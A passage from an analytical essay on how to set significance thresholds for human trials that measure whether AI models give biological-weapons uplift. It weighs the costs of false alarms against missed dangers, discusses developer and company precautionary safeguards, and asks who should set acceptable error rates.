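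That comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI had several chances to detect a general uplift. But the mismatch remains when we count all ten accuracy tests. If GPT-4 helped by half a standard deviation on every task, moving the threshold from 0.001 to 0.005 would raise the chance of at least one detection from 54% to 82%, as calculated earlier. If GPT-4 didn't help at all, the move would raise the chance of a false alarm by at most 10 × 0.4 = 4 percentage points. If these two cases are equally likely, a researcher should keep the stricter threshold only if a false alarm is at least 7 times as bad as a miss.

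The other input to the calculation is the prior probability of uplift. The next table gives the best alpha for 25 people per arm.

| Relative cost of the errors | Probability of uplift 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm 4 times as bad | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Equally bad | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Miss 4 times as bad | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Miss 10 times as bad | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

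Uncertainty about the prior probability of uplift matters as much as uncertainty about how bad each error would be. Two people who agree that the errors are equally bad could defend significance thresholds anywhere from 0.05 to 0.46 if one thinks uplift is unlikely and the other expects it.

An alpha of 0.66 means that the developer should add safeguards unless the AI arm does worse than the control arm by at least 0.12 standard deviations. When misses are this costly and the trial is this small, the developer should start by assuming that the model is dangerous, and the trial's result will only occasionally justify dropping that assumption. The equivalence test also starts from an assumption of danger. With a limit of half a standard deviation and 25 people per arm, an equivalence test at 0.05 clears a dangerous model 5% of the time and fails to clear a harmless one 45% of the time. If the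 model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless before the trial, this test is the best choice when a miss is about 4 times as bad as a false alarm, exactly the reverse of the ratio for an ordinary test at 0.05.

### One alpha for every sample size

Using the same alpha in every trial does not mean giving false alarms and missed dangers the same relative weight in every trial. The next table is again based on an uplift of half a standard deviation and even odds.

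| People per arm | Best alpha if the errors are equally bad | Miss rate at 0.05 | Costs that would justify 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 70% | False alarm 3.4 times as bad |
| 25 | 0.19 | 45% | False alarm 3.8 times as bad |
| 50 | 0.11 | 20% | False alarm 2.7 times as bad |
| 100 | 0.04 | 3% | Miss 1.5 times as bad |
| 200 | 0.006 | 0.04% | Miss about 70 times as bad |

In a trial with 200 people per arm, almost no misses remain at an alpha of 0.05, so a researcher who keeps that alpha accepts avoidable false alarms for only a slight reduction in misses. The row for 50 people also shows a gap in Cohen's reasoning. He set the miss rate at four times the false-alarm rate because he considered false alarms four times as serious. But an alpha of 0.05 with 80% power is the best combination when false alarms are 2.7 times as serious, because the best alpha depends on how quickly misses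 fall as false alarms rise, not on the ratio of the two rates.

Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial to have 90% power. At that power, an alpha of 0.05 implies that a false alarm is about 1.7 times as bad as a miss. They later calculated that the trial had 36% power to detect a model that doubles the odds of success, and at that power the same alpha implies a ratio of about 3.6. The ratio rose because participants found the tasks harder than expected, not because anyone had changed their mind about the danger.

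Ecologists have faced the same problem in environmental monitoring. According to Journal of Ecology Blog's *Evidence that study-specific optimal α levels offer substantial benefits over using α=0.05* (2012), Canada's programme for monitoring environmental effects used an alpha of 0.05 in every study, which implied inconsistent views of how serious false alarms are relative to missed effects. It would have made fewer errors overall with an alpha chosen for each study. Mudge and colleagues add that a fixed alpha doesn't prevent bias, since anyone who wants a non-significant result can run a small study. They ask whether natural resource industries should be encouraged to design impact studies that could detect only extreme damage. A developer could likewise design a trial that could detect only extreme uplift, without breaking any statistical rule.

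### When nobody knows the costs

Choosing alpha this way requires guessing how bad each error is and how likely uplift is before the trial, and a bad guess can do more harm than the convention it replaces. Suppose a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, but a developer believes a miss is ten times as bad and so uses an alpha of 0.66. If uplift is as likely as not, the average error rate is 34%, compared with 25% at the usual alpha of 0.05.

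Mudge and colleagues recommend treating the two errors as equally serious unless there is a strong reason not to. If there is one, they suggest that the people affected might agree on a rough ratio, such as one error being twice as serious as the other, without putting a price on either. This seems realistic for uplift trials. A committee might agree that missing a large uplift is at least as bad as a needless restriction, even though it would probably not agree on the cost of a pandemic in dollars. That judgment alone rules out an alpha of 0.005 for a trial with 25 people per arm, unless uplift was very unlikely to begin with.

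The minimax rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed for cases where researchers have no basis for a prior, avoids the need for one. Researchers choose the alpha that makes the larger of the two expected losses as small as possible. With 25 people per arm and misses counted as four times as bad as false alarms, this gives an alpha of about 0.34 and a miss rate of about 9%. Jeffrey thought the rule too pessimistic for general use because it assumes whichever prior is worst for the experimenter. He conceded that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but he knew of no account of when. A possible catastrophe is an obvious candidate, though researchers must still decide how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, which is harder to agree on than the prior.

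### What each error costs

OpenAI made its remark about misses because it wanted the study to serve as a tripwire, and a tripwire that fails to go off gives false reassurance. It pointed out that many modern statistical methods exist to prevent false positives and p-hacking, which are the main worries in academic research. A scientist who misses a real effect can usually try again, but a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot take them back.

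The expected harm of a miss is the harm of a pandemic multiplied by the increase in its probability when the developer fails to add safeguards. That increase may be very small. OpenAI found that detailed methods and troubleshooting tips were already easy to find online, while bioterrorism has been rare. It inferred that people are more likely to be stopped by a lack of laboratory access and expertise than by a lack of information. Suppose a pandemic does a million units of harm and a needless restriction does 5. If missed uplift raises the probability of a pandemic by 1 in 100,000, the miss does 10 units of expected harm, twice as much as the false alarm. If it raises the probability by 1 in 10,000, the miss is 20 times as bad. No uplift trial measures this increase, and experts could easily disagree about it by more than a factor of ten.

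False alarms also do harm. The knowledge that would help an attacker also helps students and medical researchers, and a model that refuses their questions slows useful work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists weakened trust among the results of overestimating what AI can do, and complacency and underinvestment in safety among the results of underestimating it.

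False alarms can easily erode trust in warnings when real uplift is uncommon. Suppose one model in ten gives half a standard deviation of uplift, and developers test each model with 25 people per arm. About a third of the warnings are correct at an alpha of 0.19, but only one in seven is correct at 0.66. Policymakers who have seen six false warnings may ignore a seventh that is correct, so a very lenient alpha can also lead to missed dangers.

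The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on the response it triggers. Withholding a model altogether does much more harm than blocking a narrow set of questions. The Los Alamos researchers hoped that observing people in the laboratory would reveal where controls "might limit malicious use while enabling beneficial use". Such controls would reduce the harm from false alarms and so justify a higher alpha.

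A false alarm does the least harm when it only triggers another trial. A developer could run a first trial with 25 people per arm at an alpha of 0.19, then follow any positive result with a new trial of 100 per arm at 0.04. A model that provides no uplift would test positive in both trials less than 1% of the time, and the two trials together would catch an uplift of half a standard deviation about 78% of the time. The small trial alone, set to the same false-alarm rate, would miss about three quarters of such uplifts. However, the follow-up takes months, and the developer has to decide whether to keep the model available in the meantime.

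### Safeguards without proof of uplift

Developers have sometimes added protections before anyone had shown uplift. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which made the model's weights harder to steal and blocked a narrow range of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic added them because it could not rule out that the model needed them, which put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe without them. A human trial contributed to the decision because the measured uplift was close to Anthropic's limit. An ordinary significance test would not have taken that closeness into account.

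OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It rated the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which requires stronger safeguards under its own policy. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The burden of proof was again on showing safety. Human trials can have played only a small part in the decision, because the rating concerns novices and Hong and colleagues did not publish their laboratory trial until 2026.

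That trial later found no significant uplift from models of the same period, but this does not show that the precautions were a false alarm. The result is consistent with a doubling of the success rate, and a precaution should be judged by the evidence available when it was taken. Both companies also released their products on schedule, so their customers lost relatively little if the danger was not real.

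The decisions of 2026 are harder to classify. Doubt had been enough to trigger the stricter protections for Opus 4, but Anthropic's doubts about Claude Mythos 5 were not enough to place that model above the higher threshold, for novel weapons. There may be good reasons to demand more evidence for the higher threshold. For example, if it requires much more burdensome safeguards, a false alarm would do more harm. But a company that requires stronger evidence for one threshold than for another should say so and explain why.

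Human trials do not seem to have settled the question for Mythos 5's successor, because most of the case rested on weaknesses testers observed in it. Reflection's trial of its Beam model was too small to shift the burden of proof either way.

### Who should set the error rates

Developers have the best access to the evidence. They can test a model before release and without its refusals, and they know which safeguards are feasible and what drawbacks they would have for users. Outsiders need time to gather the same knowledge, and the model may be outdated by then.

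Even honest developers also have a conflict of interest. A false alarm costs the developer sales and delays its release, while most of the harm from a miss falls on other people. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad for society as a false alarm, but the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm from a miss and all of the harm from a false alarm. The two errors are then equally bad for the developer. With 25 people per arm and even odds that the uplift is real, it would choose an alpha of 0.19, whereas the best choice for society would be 0.66. Legal liability and concern for its reputation narrow the gap, but only if someone could trace an attack back to the model.

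The dioxin slides are a warning about what may happen when interested parties classify borderline data. Douglas does not accuse any of the pathologists of dishonesty, and the three evaluations may have differed because the categories were unclear or had changed. But the chemical company, the regulator and the paper industry each arranged one of the evaluations, so it is reasonable to ask how the choice of pathologist affected the result.

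Independent evaluators have no product to sell, and one that tests several companies' models can apply the same standard to all of them. But independence is a matter of degree. The Los Alamos trial was publicly funded and run at a public laboratory, but OpenAI provided access to the model, and the researchers thank two OpenAI employees for technical help. They disclosed this, and there is no sign that it affected the results. Still, an evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. An evaluator can also be biased in the other direction, because finding dangers can bring it attention and funding. Evaluators also have no more right than developers to decide how much risk the public should accept.

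The best argument for public bodies is their right to make this decision. Citizens bear most of the harm from a missed danger and much of the harm from a needless restriction, and they can hold a government to account for how it weighs the two. Governments also have classified information about who might attempt an attack, which affects how much harm a missed danger is likely to do. But they work slowly and often lack staff who understand the models, and companies or voters may press them to relax a standard just when it starts to matter.

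A public body could set the smallest uplift of concern and the highest acceptable chance of clearing a model that provides it, after hearing from biologists, developers and others about the consequences of false alarms and missed dangers. Independent evaluators could grade the answers and run the analysis, and developers could supply the models and pay for the trials. This division of work is close to what Jeffrey wanted, except that the evaluators would also have to publish, as far as security allows, the judgements Douglas describes, such as how they graded borderline answers.

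Like an equivalence test, such a rule would reward larger trials. Suppose the rule allows a 5% chance of clearing a model that gives half a standard deviation of uplift. A developer that tests 25 people per arm will face needless restrictions on 45% of its harmless models. With 100 per arm, the figure is about 3%.
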